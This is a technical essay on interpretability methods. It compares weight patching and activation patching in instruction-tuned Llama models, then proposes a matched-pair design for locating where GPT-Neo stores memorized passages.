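$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\sum_{p\in c}(\theta_p^{\text{tuned}}-\theta_p^{\text{base}})\,\dfrac{\partial F(\text{base},x)}{\partial\theta_p}}{F(\text{tuned},x)-F(\text{base},x)}\right]$$

Each weight contributes its gradient in the base model multiplied by how much training changed it. Unlike in Stoehr's ranking, a weight with a large gradient scores zero if training did not change it.

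The table shows how many of the top 20 heads and top 1,000 neurons were the same under the exact and first-order scores, averaged over the six tasks.

| Model | Heads in common | Neurons in common | Time for all neurons, exact | Time for all neurons, first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 66.0% | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| 8 billion | 67.5% | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| 13 billion | 66.0% | 49.0% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

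(An appendix describes the MLP comparison as one between the top 10 layers, which doesn't match the main text.)

Two random selections would share only a few per cent of their heads and under 1% of their neurons, so the estimate is useful for finding candidates. But in the largest model, it missed half of the neurons that exact patching ranked in the top 1,000. Using the true change in each weight does not remove the error of a straight-line approximation. Sun and colleagues recommend checking the top candidates by exact patching, which seems wise.

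### Shallow neurons, middle heads and late neurons

The two kinds of patching selected different components. On the capital-letters task, activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching favoured neurons in the shallow layers. Sun and colleagues propose that the shallow neurons carry what the model learned about the instruction, and that the middle heads gather this information and pass it on. Neurons in later layers then turn it into output. These later layers can't affect a signal measured before them, so the researchers studied them by comparing the models' next-token probabilities instead.

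Disabling a few middle heads badly damaged the tuned model's ability to write in capitals, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the shallow neurons recovered much more. The heads' weak result is less informative than it looks, because the appendix indicates that the restoration copied weights, and a head that only routes information has little new in its weights to copy.

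The attention weights are better evidence for routing. The important heads attended much more to the instruction's words than they did in the base model. The researchers also traced which neurons fed into the top 20 heads. Weight patching had already selected about 35% of these neurons, averaged over the heads and tasks. Some of that overlap arises because both rankings multiply the same weight differences by closely related gradients.

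What the models learned may be less concentrated in shallow neurons than it appears. In weight patching, the researchers copied all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output matrices, because in some of the models several heads share their keys and values. This puts heads at a disadvantage that they don't have under activation patching, which replaced a head's whole output.

Weight patching may also underrate later components. Suppose training changes an early component's output from 0 to 1 and raises a late component's weight on that value from 0 to 1. The tuned model outputs 1, but copying only one component's weights into the base model gives 0, because each component needs the other, as in the min network. This problem affects late components more, since more of their input comes from parts of the model that training has changed. Copying weights from the base model into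 the tuned one would reveal both components.

The evidence for the hierarchy is strongest for the capital-letters instruction, on which the researchers ran most of their detailed tests. For the other instructions, they found a similar division of labour but mostly different individual components. They chose the six tasks because each gave a strong enough internal signal, so the pattern may not hold for instructions that lack one.

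### A matched pair for a memorized passage

Sun and colleagues didn't study memorized text, and they write that uses beyond instruction following "remain to be validated". Still, the distinction between carrying a signal and having learned it could explain why weight and circuit methods select different parts of a model for the same recitation. Some components' weights would have changed when the model learned the passage, while other components would pass the result on to the output much as they do for any text. A circuit search would find both kinds and might rank the second higher, but a weight score that includes the change made by training would favour the first.

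This would not necessarily put the stored text in shallow neurons. Early layers can use an instruction because it is in the prompt, but the continuation of a passage is not in the prompt, so the model may first have to combine the prompt's words to identify the passage. The evidence from random sequences suggests that attention does this and an MLP then supplies the continuation. The stages could therefore come in a different order than in the Llama models, even if the same distinction applies.

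The existing results on GPT-Neo can't settle whether the part that matters in a run is the part to change, because Lasy's group did not name the components in their circuits and Stoehr's group computed gradients only on the fully trained model.

A proper test would need two models that differ only in whether they have learned the passage, much like Huang's control and treatment versions of Pythia. With a known continuation, researchers would not need an internal signal like the one for instructions. They could use the loss $L$ on the continuation and give each component the score

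$$\frac{L_{\text{without}}-L_{\text{copied}}}{L_{\text{without}}-L_{\text{with}}},$$

where $L_{\text{copied}}$ is the loss of the model without the passage after it receives that component's weights from the other model. If the losses were 3.0 without the passage, 0.1 with it and 2.4 after copying one MLP block, the block would score 0.21. For a gradient-based estimate, starting from the model without the passage would largely avoid saturation, because that model isn't yet confident about the text.

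The same pair of models would improve the circuit search. Both could receive the same prompt while the experimenter exchanged activations between them one edge at a time, so the result could no longer depend on a difference between two prompts, such as whether "." or "who" comes next. A component with a high activation score and a low weight score would probably be passing information on. If both scores were high, its own weights would have learned something useful for the passage. It would be important to copy all four matrices of each head, because the most prominent result in Stoehr's map was a value matrix, and Sun and colleagues left value matrices out. GPT-Neo's heads don't share their values, so each head's value matrix can be copied too.

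Huang and colleagues tested individual components by running the treatment model's activations through the control model's weights, which is close to weight patching in the opposite direction. But they did not copy the treatment model's weights into the control model to see whether it would start to recite. Because the treatment model's training data included several new passages, the weight differences would also mix the effects of all of them, so isolating the effect of one passage would require a separate pair of models for that passage. If training confined the passage to chosen weights, the pair would also provide a known location against which to check the scores.

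No matching model exists for the paragraphs that GPT-Neo memorized during its original training. Making one for any one of them would mean repeating the training without that paragraph and its near-duplicates.
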